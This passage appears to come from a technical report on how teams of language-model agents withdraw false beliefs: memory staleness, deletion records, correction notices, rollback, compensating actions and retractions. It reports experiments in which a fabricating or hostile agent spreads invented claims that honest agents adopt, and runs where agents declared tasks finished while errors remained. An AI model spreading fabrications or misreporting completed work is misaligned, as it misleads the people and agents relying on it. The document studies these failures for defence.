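Even with a complete log, an agent may recognise that a conclusion is out of date but replace it with another wrong one. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured failures at these two steps separately. They simulated a personal assistant that stored facts about its user, including values that depended on the user's own definitions. For example, the user might define an important contact as anyone with whom they had had a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. They then revised records, deleted them or changed the definitions.

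Among the items whose correct value changed, let m be the share that the memory fails to mark as out of date, r the share of reworked items that it gets right, and a the share of the remaining items that are right anyway, for instance because newer records led to a new value. The share of changed items that are right afterwards is

(1 − m)r + ma.

Suppose a team misses 20% of stale conclusions, and 10% of the missed ones turn out to be right anyway. If the team reworks the 80% it catches with 90% accuracy, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the conclusions end up right, and perfect detection would raise this to 90%. If it reworks them with only 25% accuracy, 22% end up right, and perfect detection would add just three points, so the team should improve its repairs first.

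After a change of definition, a memory system that detected no changes had 7.5% of the affected values right. Another system detected nearly every change and used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to rework the values, but had only 6.7% right. A test of final answers alone would not distinguish the first system's failure to detect changes from the second's failure to rework the values correctly. When a program applied the new definition exactly, all the reworked values were right.

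The four open models that Xu and colleagues tested reworked at most 25% of values of this kind correctly, compared with at least 91% for exact recomputation. Larger models did much better when given enough of the records. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reworked 50.0% correctly from a selection of records and 91.8% from all of them, but this took up to 44,357 tokens per value. More evidence did not help Qwen3.5-9B, which reworked only 7.1% correctly with all the records.

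Models can also write a program for each definition and run it after every change. After revisions to records, programs written by Qwen3.5-9B raised its accuracy on these values by 57.4 percentage points, compared with the 82.9 points that exact recomputation would have gained. But after deletions, its programs scored 15.1 points lower than the model itself on ordinary facts, mostly because they returned values for records that no longer existed.

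The links in a log can also cover too few records to reveal a change. When the memory monitored only the groups of records the model had cited, it missed 16.9% of the changed items after revisions and 32.4% after changes of definition. In most of these cases, a relevant record arrived after the model had stored the item, or an old one dropped out of the period the definition covered. Monitoring every record in the same source, such as the whole calendar, caught nearly all the changes but made the memory rework almost everything at each check.

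The temperature team could have the same problem after it corrects b1 to 70 °C. If the log links b1 only to the mean reading from day 1, nothing will mark b1 as out of date when the machine reaches 80 °C on day 8. A short program that reads the current unit and the latest readings would update b1 after either changed. The team would still have to check that the program uses the right sensors and make it report missing data instead of returning the last value.

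## Getting a correction to every agent, and making it last

Copies of a false belief remain in agents' private memories and current contexts after the team repairs the shared store. The team also has to get the correction to every agent, stop old copies from restoring the error, and check that the agents who read the correction use it.

### How a deleted belief comes back

Agents often work on separate copies of the same notes, which software synchronises from time to time. If one agent deletes a note that another still has, the software detects that the note is missing from the first agent's copy, but not whether the agent deleted it or never received it. Ordinary synchronisation software treats the note as never received and copies it back.

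Demers, Gealy and colleagues (1989), in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance*, a paper first published in 1987, met this problem at Xerox, where several hundred servers held copies of a directory of names and addresses. The servers spread changes in two ways:

- With direct mail, the server that receives a change sends it to all the others at once. This is quick, but some messages get lost, and the sender may not know about every server.
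- With anti-entropy, each server regularly picks another at random and compares data with it. For each item, both keep the version with the later timestamp. This is slower, but every change eventually reaches every server.

A team of agents can immediately send a correction to every agent that the log lists as a reader of b0 (the belief that the readings are in Fahrenheit). The list may be incomplete, so each agent should also check for corrections itself, for example at the start of every session.

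When only a few agents are still uninformed, asking for corrections works better than waiting to receive them. Suppose 10% of a large group of servers have missed a change. If every server asks another at random for updates, a server stays uninformed only if the one it asks is uninformed too, so the uninformed share falls to 0.1², or 1%, after one round and to 0.01% after two. If each informed server instead contacts another at random, about 4% are still uninformed after one round and 1.6% after two, according to the formula given by Demers and colleagues.

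### Deletion records

Neither method can spread a deletion, because a missing item gives the servers nothing to send. Demers and colleagues therefore replaced each deleted item with a "death certificate", which programmers now usually call a tombstone. It carries a timestamp, spreads like any other data and removes any older copy of the item from each server it reaches.

Suppose agents A, B and C each keep a synchronised copy of the team's notes, and all three copies contain b0, dated day 1. On day 6, A learns that the readings are in Celsius.

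| Event | If A only deletes b0 | If A leaves a deletion record |
|---|---|---|
| Day 6: A removes b0 | B and C still have b0 | B and C still have b0 |
| Day 6: A synchronises with B | A gets b0 back from B | The record is newer than b0, so B drops b0 and keeps the record |
| Day 7: B synchronises with C | All three still have b0 | C drops b0 and keeps the record |
| Day 8: C restores an old backup | All three still have b0 | b0 returns briefly, and the record removes it at the next synchronisation |

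Adding a note with the correct unit would not be enough for the team in the middle column, because all three copies would still contain b0.

### How long to keep a record

If the team discards a deletion record while an old copy of b0 still exists, the copy can spread again. Demers and colleagues considered keeping each record until every server had confirmed receiving it, but in a network of several hundred servers, at least one was often unreachable for hours or days, which delayed confirmation. Discarding records after a fixed period, such as 30 days, is simpler, but a copy that survives longer than that can spread again.

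They solved this by having most servers discard the record after the first period while a few, chosen at random, kept it much longer. If an old copy later reaches one of these servers, it reactivates the record and spreads it again. Keeping a record on only r of n servers takes r/n of the space, so the researchers estimated that the same storage could extend protection from 30 days to several years. With r = 4, the chance that all four servers keeping the record have failed by the time half of all servers have failed is 1 in 16.

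A reactivated record has to keep its original date. Suppose the team finds on day 9 that the thermometer was broken and reinstates b0, and an old copy reactivates the record on day 20. If the record were redated to day 20, it would delete the reinstated belief. Demers and colleagues give each record a second timestamp, which controls how the record spreads but not what it deletes.

A team of five agents can keep a few lines about each withdrawn belief for as long as the project lasts, since these records take up little space. Software can compare new entries with the records so that the agents don't have to hold them in context. *MMLA* (2026), a design for agent memory, points out that a system that has purged its deletion records can't guarantee that old items won't return unless an outside ledger still lists them. A record doesn't show that anyone has erased the source documents or backups.

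### Copies that a deletion record misses

In the Xerox directory, every copy of an item had the same name, so the system could use a deletion record to identify each copy. Agents, however, reword what they read. If C's summary contains "sensor values are °F", an exact match with b0 will fail, and the team has to find the summary through the links in its log or by comparing meanings.

Search indexes can cause the same problem within a single store. Many memory systems search by meaning, comparing numerical representations of text called embeddings. *MRMS* (2026) notes that an old embedding often stays searchable after someone has corrected the claim. In the system it proposes, every index entry points to exactly one record. Once that record is withdrawn, the entry can stay for audits but can't bring the text into an agent's context. Ding and colleagues' survey found no work that formally described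 how a deletion should reach dependent entries, indexes, summaries and later actions, with proof that nothing remained.

A false belief can also return as a new entry if an agent rereads the outdated document. Under the timestamp rule, that entry counts as a legitimate reinstatement. For agents' beliefs, a safer rule is to send any entry that matches a withdrawn claim to a checker, unless it cites evidence the team has not already rejected. The deletion record therefore has to include the reason for the withdrawal, in this case that the document is out of date.

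Errors can return even when an agent shares its notes with nobody. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated home. The agent's memory recorded that it was in the bathroom and that a pot contained an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty, but it corrected only the location. A later update made the location wrong again, although nothing in the home had changed. This is one selected case, but it shows why a correction should also be stored somewhere the agent doesn't rewrite.

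### When every agent receives the correction

Yu and colleagues also tested corrections in their network of one fabricator and five honest agents, this time with all agents running the small model Qwen3-8B. The fabricator stopped sending messages at round 5, and the researchers recorded what the honest agents accepted at round 10.

| Measure | Applied | Honest agents that accept the claim | Claims that all five accept |
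|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently | From the start | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official source" label on genuine web pages | From the start | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One refuting article on the shared web | After round 5 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Notice sent to every agent | After round 5 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The label probably did little because the genuine pages never mentioned the invented people and products, so they didn't contradict the claims. The refuting article had to compete with everything the fabricator and the persuaded agents had already published, and each search showed only three results. The notice avoided this competition by going straight into each agent's messages. It quoted the claim, said a review had found it false, and told agents not to treat or share it as fact. It didn't explain why the claim was false or provide correct information to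 replace it.

At 27.8%, an average of 1.4 of the five agents still accept the claim, although every agent received the notice. Teams in which all five accept it account for 10.9 of the 27.8 points, and teams in which one to four accept it account for the other 16.9. This second group makes up about 21% of all teams if four agents in each accept the claim (16.9/0.8), or about 85% if only one does (16.9/0.2). Including the 10.9% of teams in which all five accept it, somewhere between 32% and 95% of teams still have at least one agent that accepts the claim.

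In the temperature team, that one agent might be E, which handles the supplier. It could go on cancelling cooling equipment or write b0 back into the store. The researchers followed the agents for only five rounds after the notice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining believers would persuade the others again or drop the belief themselves. The notice did break the unanimity in most teams, and open disagreement gives the agents a reason to check.

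These figures apply to one small model. Yu and colleagues did not test corrections on more cautious models such as Claude Opus 5.

Authoritative corrections have failed with another model too. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026), groups of five agents discussed a false premise, such as that eating only lemons cures cancer, for four turns before receiving an authoritative statement of the truth. Only 26% to 27% of the Gemini 2.5 Flash groups recovered, whether or not a program also asked the agents to look for flaws in their consensus. In 94% of the replies Arman examined after such a request, the agents kept the false premise and offered a new mechanism to support it. With GPT-4o-mini, the same request raised recovery by 17.7 percentage points. The starting prompts encouraged the agents to elaborate on the premise, which may have made it harder to give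 up.

### Removing the old text

The notice in Yu and colleagues' experiment left the earlier messages, notes and articles in place. Removing the false claim from what agents read may work better. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) studied agents that were scheduling meetings while hostile colleagues repeatedly claimed that one participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where an agent had accepted the claim, the researchers asked it again whether the participant was travelling. When the agent was given the full conversation, 58% of the answers were false and 18% were correct. After a program removed the messages that contributed most to the false answer, 2% were false and 80% were correct. In a separate task about allocating work, removing messages disrupted good and poor choices alike.

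The benefit of removing outdated statements depends on identifying them correctly. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, gave three models sets of about ten remembered statements, some of them out of date. When every statement was labelled correctly, dropping the outdated ones raised accuracy by 17.5 to 23.4 points compared with showing everything unlabelled. When about half the labels were wrong, dropping the statements labelled outdated lowered accuracy by about 18 points. On GPT-4o-mini, keeping all the statements and showing their labels raised accuracy by 15.7 points when the labels were correct, but lowered it by up to 11.8 when they were unreliable. Wrongly dropping a current statement did more harm than wrongly keeping an outdated one.

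While the unit is still in dispute, it is safer to show both claims in the notes that agents read. Once the thermometer check has settled the unit, the temperature team should remove b0 from those notes and keep it only in the log. Agents that already have b0 in their contexts need a notice that names it. A new agent needs only the correct unit, since reading about the old one would put the false claim into its context.

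### How models handle a withdrawal

An agent that accepts a correction still has to work out what follows from it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this on ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose B has priority and the model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. If B also has the highest score, B is still the right choice. Otherwise, the model has to choose someone else.

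The table includes three established tests of reasoning. One, bAbI, involves keeping track of a changing situation, and the other two involve logical inference.

| Task | Correct before the withdrawal | Correct afterwards, when the answer still stands | Correct afterwards, when it must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
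| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

In three of the four tasks, the models did worse when the original answer was still right. When a reason was withdrawn, they often treated the conclusion as withdrawn too. In some answers, the model dropped a candidate who had lost priority from the comparison and chose between the other two. The high figures in the last column may partly reflect the same habit, because a model that changes its answer after any withdrawal will often be right when a change is needed. On bAbI, the models more often made the opposite mistake and kept an answer that had lost its support.

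When the answer was still correct, letting the models write a short explanation first raised accuracy on the candidate task from 46.7% to 74.5%. It also helped on the other tasks, but accuracy on ProofWriter reached only 41.2%. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy in these cases by an average of 3.2 points. Training them on examples of the same task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. Models trained only on choosing candidates gained 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other tasks, so they may have learned the pattern of one task rather than a general way to revise beliefs.

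An agent that reads "b0 is withdrawn" might thus wrongly drop b3 (sensor 4 is faulty), which the maintenance report still supports, or wrongly keep b2 (no extra cooling is needed), which nothing supports any more. Withdrawing a statement also removes a reason to believe it without asserting the opposite, so a notice should make clear whether the team has only lost its evidence for b0 or has found that b0 is false.

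### How corrections work on people

People also keep using information they know has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert demonstrated it in 1994 with a story about a warehouse fire. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard version of the task, in which participants read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire and later read that this was wrong. When asked what could have caused the explosions, they still tend to mention the liquids. A correction usually reduces the influence of the false information, but often not to the level seen in people who never read it. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), the effect occurs even in people who remember the correction well.

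Misinformation has only a small influence on average after it is corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of 0.05 between having read misinformation that was later corrected and still being influenced by it. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original error. Corrections worked less well if the misinformation had come from a credible source, if people had heard it several times, or if time had passed before the correction. These last three conditions all apply to b0 by day 6. On this evidence, the team should send its notice as early as it can, and agent A, which wrote b0, would be a good sender.

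Including a replacement explanation in a correction seems to help. Johnson and Seifert observed in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* that discredited information keeps its influence when it supplies the cause of an event. Withdrawing the information without replacing it leaves the event unexplained. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that refutations with an alternative explanation work better than bare retractions.

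The evidence on how detailed a correction should be is less consistent. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections work best when they include a detailed reason. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites a meta-analysis in which misinformation persisted more strongly when corrections were more detailed, and another that found no significant benefit from correcting misinformation about science. Whether correcting science misinformation works is still in dispute, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) respond to critics in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

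Timing had a similar effect in people and in Yu and colleagues' agents. In *How to Unring the Bell*, Walter and Murphy found that rebuttals worked better on people than advance warnings did, just as the specific notice worked better on the agents than the general reminder did. A language model works from the text in its context, not from human memory, so results from people can suggest what to put in a notice but can't show that it will work on agents.

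### What a notice should contain

These findings suggest a notice with six parts. The support for them differs.

| Part | In the notice about b0 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim | Entry b0, "the readings are in Fahrenheit", which agent A logged on day 1, is false | Reasoning; the notice that worked best for Yu and colleagues quoted the claim, but they did not test this part separately |
| The replacement | The readings are in Celsius, so the machine runs at 70 °C | Experiments on people |
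| The reason | A hand-held thermometer showed about 70 °C on day 6, and the sensor document is out of date | Experiments on people, with mixed results on detail; reasoning about how b0 could return |
| What it affects | b1, b2, the alarm file, which needs the value 50, and the email to the supplier | Indirect evidence from experiments on agents |
| What still stands | b3, because of the maintenance report | Indirect evidence from experiments on models |
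| An acknowledgement | Each reader states how hot the machine is | Reasoning, with some support from experiments on agents |

The evidence for listing what the error affects comes from Chae and colleagues, whose supply-chain assistant made more mistakes when an outdated conclusion stayed in its memory. However, they removed the conclusion from memory and did not test whether naming it in a notice would be enough. Park and colleagues showed that models drop conclusions that still stand, but did not show that listing those conclusions prevents this. A general instruction to reconsider the evidence helped little, so naming b3 and its remaining support seems worth the extra line.

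The acknowledgement should test whether the agent uses the correction. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) compared agents' private answers with what they said in group discussions. Agents that still had the right answer often did not defend it, and agents that had lost it rarely said so. A reply of "noted" is weak evidence that an agent has adopted the correction. It is better to ask each agent privately a question whose answer depends on which belief it holds. An agent that still relies on b0 will put the machine at 21 °C, and one that has adopted the correction will put it at 70 °C.

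An agent may answer correctly while the correction notice is in its context, then return to the false belief b0 after its context is next summarized, so the team should ask the question again in a later session. The team should also record which agents have answered. Agent E should not write to the supplier again until it has given the right temperature.

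## Rolling back state and undoing actions

A team that finds a shared false belief can also roll back to a checkpoint, a state saved before the error, and start again from there. The team doesn't need to trace what depended on the error, because a rollback discards everything done since the checkpoint, including correct work. But a rollback restores only what the team has saved, such as files and memories, so it can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

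Few agent memory systems support rollback, which Ding and colleagues call "the rarest capability" in their survey. Researchers have since begun to measure how well agents recover when an action goes wrong, though mostly with single agents.

### What a checkpoint restores

An agent's state includes its context, its notes, its files and whatever its tools have changed, and a checkpoint may cover only some of these. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which examines 12 checkpointing systems, describes how two common frameworks work. CrewAI saves a checkpoint after each completed task by default. LangGraph saves a workflow's state between steps, and a developer can restart from any earlier save. LangGraph then reruns all the later steps, including tool calls, so if one of them sends an email, the recipient may get it twice.

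*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent can call a rollback tool if it gives a concrete reason, and it returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The temperature team would need such a lesson, because if it restored agent A to the start of day 1 with no memory of day 6, A would probably open the outdated document again and record the same belief, b0 (the readings are in Fahrenheit).

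### The domino effect

When agents exchange messages, restoring one to an earlier state can force others to roll back too. Suppose agents P and Q work together for a day, and each saves its state whenever convenient. In this timeline, p0 to p2 and q0 to q1 are checkpoints, and m1 to m4 are messages.

| | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 | 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
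| Agent P | saves p0 | reads m1 | saves p1 | sends m2 | | reads m3 | saves p2 | sends m4 |
| Agent Q | saves q0 | sends m1 | | reads m2 | saves q1 | sends m3 | | reads m4 |

At 17:00, P discovers a mistake that it made after 15:00.

1. P returns to p2. In that state it has not sent m4, but Q has read m4 and may have used it, so Q returns to q1.
2. At q1, Q has not sent m3, but P had already read m3 when it saved p2. P returns to p1.
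3. At p1, P has not sent m2, but Q had read m2 when it saved q1. Q returns to q0.
4. At q0, Q has not sent m1, but P had read m1 when it saved p1. P returns to p0.

Both agents have lost the whole day's work because of a mistake less than two hours old. Randell and Xu (2025) trace the name "domino effect" to a 1975 paper on fault-tolerant software, which also proposed a coordinated recovery strategy for interacting processes.

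A set of checkpoints, one for each agent, is consistent if restoring it leaves no agent having read a message that its sender has not yet sent. In the timeline, only p0 and q0 form a consistent pair. A message that has been sent but not yet read does less harm because the software can deliver it again if it kept a copy.

One remedy is for the agents to save their states together. If P and Q had both done so at 14:30, when neither had an unread message, they would have lost two and a half hours of work. The other remedy is to log messages so that an agent can reread them after rolling back. Johnson and Zwaenepoel prove in *Recovery in Distributed Systems Using Optimistic Message Logging and Checkpointing* that the domino effect cannot occur if the system eventually logs every message. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*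 that log-based methods also record events whose outcome could differ on a second run. For a language model, these include its outputs, since it may word m4 differently the next time.

Engineers developed these methods mainly for crashes, where the lost messages are sound and the aim is to recover them. A team withdrawing a false belief must not replay the messages that contain it. It also has to treat the shared store as another participant. If it restored all five agents to day 1 but not the store, they would find b0 there again.

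### Time Warp and anti-messages

Jefferson, in *Virtual Time* (1985), describes a system called Time Warp that cancels individual messages. It coordinates many processes (running programs), for example in a simulation, where each process has its own clock of simulated time. Each message carries the simulated time at which its receiver should process it. Processes work ahead without waiting for one another and go back if a message arrives late. In Jefferson's example, a process has reached time 162 when a message for time 135 arrives:

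1. The process restores the last state it saved before 135 and sets its clock to 135.
2. For every message it sent between 135 and 162, it sends an anti-message, a copy marked with a minus sign.
3. When a message and its anti-message meet in the receiver's queue, both disappear. If the receiver had not yet processed the message, it does not have to go back.
4. If the receiver had processed the message, it goes back to the time of that message and sends anti-messages of its own.
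5. Each process then works forward again, the first one with the late message in its proper place.

An anti-message that overtakes its message waits in the queue and cancels the message on arrival.

The cancellations can pass through many processes, and even in circles, without a domino effect. Every message is received at a later simulated time than it was sent, so a rollback to one time can only trigger rollbacks to later times. Processes also keep their incoming messages and can reprocess the valid ones. At worst, every process returns to time 135.

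In the temperature team, A would send anti-messages for b0 to the other four agents. B would return to its state before it read b0 and cancel b1 (the machine runs at 21 °C). C would then return to its state before b2 (no extra cooling is needed). But Time Warp selects what to undo by time, so each agent would cancel everything it had sent since reading b0 on day 1, including work unrelated to the unit. An anti-message also leaves the receiver with no trace of the original. That suits a simulation, but the temperature team would still need a deletion record.

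Time Warp holds back any output to the outside world until no process can roll back to a time before that output. The software can calculate this limit from the processes' clocks and the messages still waiting. An agent team can't calculate when a belief is safe from correction, because contrary evidence may turn up at any time, but it can hold an output until a particular check is complete. On day 4, for instance, the team could have held the email to the supplier until somebody had measured the machine's temperature.

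### Effects that have left the system

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, a test of how agents recover from faults, divide the effects of actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. The temperature team has all three:

| Effect | Kind | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| The value 122 in the alarm file | Reversible | Replace it with 50 and read the file back |
| The cancelled order | Compensatable | Ask the supplier to reinstate it |
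| The days without a working alarm | Irreversible | Tell the people responsible, who can inspect the machine |

A compensating action offsets an earlier one without erasing it. If an agent cancels an equipment order and then tries to reinstate it, the supplier may still charge a fee and may already have sold the equipment to someone else.

Rollback can make such effects worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that restoring a checkpoint can repeat external actions unless the system has recorded which actions already took effect. It cites a security analysis of five frameworks, which included a demonstration of a double payment. If the temperature team restored agent E to day 3, E might cancel the order a second time.

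It helps to consider how to undo an action before taking it. *POLAR* (2026) works out a sequence of recovery steps that someone can inspect before approving the action. Agent E could have noted on day 4 whether the supplier would reinstate a cancelled order, and until when.

### Sagas

In the 1980s, database researchers worked out how to organise compensating actions. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all. A long transaction can delay others because it holds the resources it uses. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga. The database guarantees that either all the short transactions finish or compensating transactions amend the part already done.

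Suppose a saga has steps T₁ to T₅ with compensations C₁ to C₅. If T₄ fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order, because later steps may rely on earlier ones. However, others can see each step's effect as soon as the step finishes, and running C₁ does not undo what they have done in the meantime.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this idea to teams of language-model agents. In its travel example, agents book a flight, a hotel and a train, and each booking has a matching cancellation. SagaLLM stores each step's inputs, outputs and reasons outside the models' contexts, along with what reversing the step would require and which steps depend on which. When a step fails, SagaLLM uses these dependencies to decide what to cancel. Separate agents with short contexts check the plans.

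Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four models working alone on four planning problems. In one problem, two cars had to collect wedding guests and run errands before a photo session at 3:00 pm. At 1:00 pm, an accident tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Claude 3.7 noted the accident but did not change the driving time.

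The SagaLLM paper reports that only SagaLLM handled the accident alert correctly, but it also calls the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible, and everyone in that plan arrives on time. The plan's driving time also matches SagaLLM's formula, which triples only the rest of the journey. The driver had covered 10 minutes of a 40-minute trip, so the total is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes. The paper faults o1 for not first asking whether the driver had already passed the accident.

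These case studies from March 2025 report no success rates. They show that keeping a record of past actions outside the planner can prevent it from rewriting those actions. But the agents made schedules and didn't cancel real bookings, so the results don't show how often compensation succeeds.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) identifies two practical requirements. The system has to find the operation that offsets each tool call and the inputs for that operation. To reinstate the cooling order, agent E may need the order number, which could be missing from its summaries by day 6. Such details are easier to record at the time of the action.

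### How often agents recover

Agents that need to undo or repeat an action often don't know whether it took effect. UndoBench measures this difficulty. In the main study by Sah and colleagues, a remote service carried out a request, such as a wire transfer, but the confirmation got lost. They ran the same task once with this fault and once without, for a total of 2,880 pairs of runs on 12 tasks with two small Llama models.

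The agents completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. In the pairs where they completed the fault-free run, they recovered from the fault 46.7% of the time. The table compares three ways of responding to the fault.

| Method | Recovered, where the agent could do the task | Runs with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Try again with an identifying key | 53.5% | 45.4% |
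| Keep a local journal of actions | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The key lets the service recognise and ignore a repeated request. Only three of the 12 tasks involved a service that did this, and in those the agents always recovered without duplicating anything. Across all the tasks, the advantage of keys was not statistically significant. The journal hardly helped because it recorded what the agent had requested, not what the service had done. Commercial models showed a similar gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault in it.

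An error message doesn't prove that an action failed either, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, therefore prevents agents from automatically repeating an action whose outcome is unknown until there is enough evidence of what happened. If agent E is unsure whether its message reinstating the order went out, it should check its sent mail or ask the supplier before ordering again. Otherwise, the team may end up with two sets of cooling equipment.

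Software that manages both retries and compensation can do much better than either alone. *Atomix* (2026) tested such a system on 30 customer-service tasks for an online shop, with faults injected at a rate of 30%. The system completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished compensations, compared with 0% to 7% for six alternatives, one of them a plain saga. Its advantage was greatest when a tool failed after taking effect but before reporting back. The figures are rough because there were only 30 tasks, but 17 successes against at most two is a large difference.

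These experiments interrupted correct actions. A team undoing the effects of a false belief first has to discover that its action was a mistake, so its overall success rate may well be lower.

### When the record and the world disagree

After an error, a team might remove the mistake from its agents' histories so that they no longer see it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach when the mistake's effects remain, in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*.

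In the first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square. The researchers saved 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from these states with different versions of the history, always leaving the wrong value in the grid. They measured recovery as the share of the next squares needing work (at most three) that held the right value at the end.

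| History | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| With an added note containing no information | 50.6% |
| With an added note naming the error and giving the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The last two versions both contained the right value, but one helped and the other did harm. A plausible reason is that an agent reading the rewritten history has no reason to revisit a square that looks finished. That can't be the full explanation, because most of the loss occurred in other squares, which the researchers can't explain.

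The two versions also differ in ways other than truth. The note came as a message from the user and made clear that work remained, and either of these could have made it more effective. About three-quarters of its benefit was in the square it named, so a notice about an error should probably name every effect that needs repair.

In the second experiment, an agent sent a change to an app's database. The researchers varied whether the change was actually in the database and whether the receipt, the database's reply to the agent, reported success or failure. The table shows how often the two models then completed the whole task.

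| State of the database | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change absent | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present | 48.9% | 38.5% |

A success receipt lowered the success rate by 17 points when the change was missing from the database and raised it by 10 points when the change was there. In a wider test, the receipt's effect clearly depended on whether the change was in the database for six of eight models. False failure receipts led to duplicated work. When the original step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again 51% of the time after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. The failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which may explain part of the difference.

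The researchers created these mismatches on purpose, but agents also produce them on their own. In 393 of 1,074 runs in which an agent had declared the grid finished, the grid still contained a wrong value, and the agent had received confirmation of entering that value.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested single notes and receipts, not a complete rollback, but their results support the rule that an agent should change the record and the world together, or state in the record how they differ. Until an agent has edited the alarm file, the log should read "the file contains 122 and needs 50", not "alarm set to 50". The entry for the supplier should keep the cancellation and add "reinstatement requested, no reply yet".

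A rollback that restores only the agents' memories breaks this rule. On day 6, the temperature team's agents would remember an order for cooling equipment as open, while the supplier had it recorded as cancelled.

### Rollback or repair for the temperature team

Rolling all five agents back to day 1 would discard five days of work by each, or about 25 agent-days, while selective repair would change only a few items.

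| Item | Return everything to day 1 | Repair selectively |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | Gone, but an agent may reread the document | Withdrawn, with a deletion record |
| b1 and b2 | Gone | Worked out again in Celsius |
| b3, "sensor 4 is faulty" | Lost, although true | Kept, on the maintenance report alone |
| Unrelated work | Lost | Kept |
| Alarm file | Back to its old setting, if the checkpoint includes it | Set to 50 |
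| Email to the supplier | Still sent, and the agents have forgotten it | Offset by a new email |

Full rollback is the better choice when R < S + pL, where R is the work it would discard, S is the effort of selective repair, p is the chance that the repair misses something, and L is the expected loss if it does. Suppose rollback would discard 25 agent-days of work, while repair takes 1 agent-day and has a 10% chance of missing an error that would waste 20 agent-days. The expected loss from repair is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 agent-days, so selective repair is better. Five agents produce 3 agent-days of work in about 14 hours, so rollback would have been the better choice if the team had found the error within that time.

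An incomplete log is also a reason to roll back. Zhao and colleagues found that when a log was missing 2% of its links, about a third of the affected items stayed in use. If p were 60%, the limit would rise to 13 agent-days, or a little over two and a half days of work by this team. Rollback also makes sense when nearly everything since the checkpoint depends on the error, when someone may have tampered with the log, or when the work stayed in an isolated environment and would take little time or compute to rerun.

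Even then, before it restores the checkpoint, the team should copy out the raw sensor readings and the maintenance report, which don't depend on b0. Keeping them would save part of the 25 agent-days. The agents also need the reason for the rollback and a list of every action that reached the outside world, starting with the email to the supplier.

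## How science withdraws findings

A rollback needs somebody who controls every copy of the record, and nobody controls the scientific literature. When a journal withdraws a paper, the papers that built on it stay as they are until their own authors or editors change them. Researchers have measured the consequences since the 1990s, and their results give an idea of what happens when a community labels an error clearly but leaves the repair to volunteers.

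### From doubt to notice

A retraction can begin with a complaint from a reader or whistleblower, or with an author who finds a mistake, and the journal then decides whether to retract. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 1,330 retracted clinical trials, journals had initiated 85.0% of the retractions and the trials' authors 9.2%. The usual standard for retraction, set by the Committee on Publication Ethics, is that honest error or misconduct has left the content so flawed that readers can't rely on the findings.

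While a journal investigates a paper, it may publish an expression of concern, a notice that the paper may have problems. A correction or retraction may follow, or the notice can stay in place permanently if the journal can't settle the question.

Once a journal has decided to retract, NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a voluntary standard for publishers and databases, recommends that the publisher:

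1. publish a retraction notice as a separate document, free to read, with the reason where possible and links in both directions between notice and paper;
2. add "RETRACTED:" to the paper's title, with the colon, so that software doesn't confuse it with a dental paper about retracted teeth;
3. put a watermark on the paper and the date of retraction on its first page;
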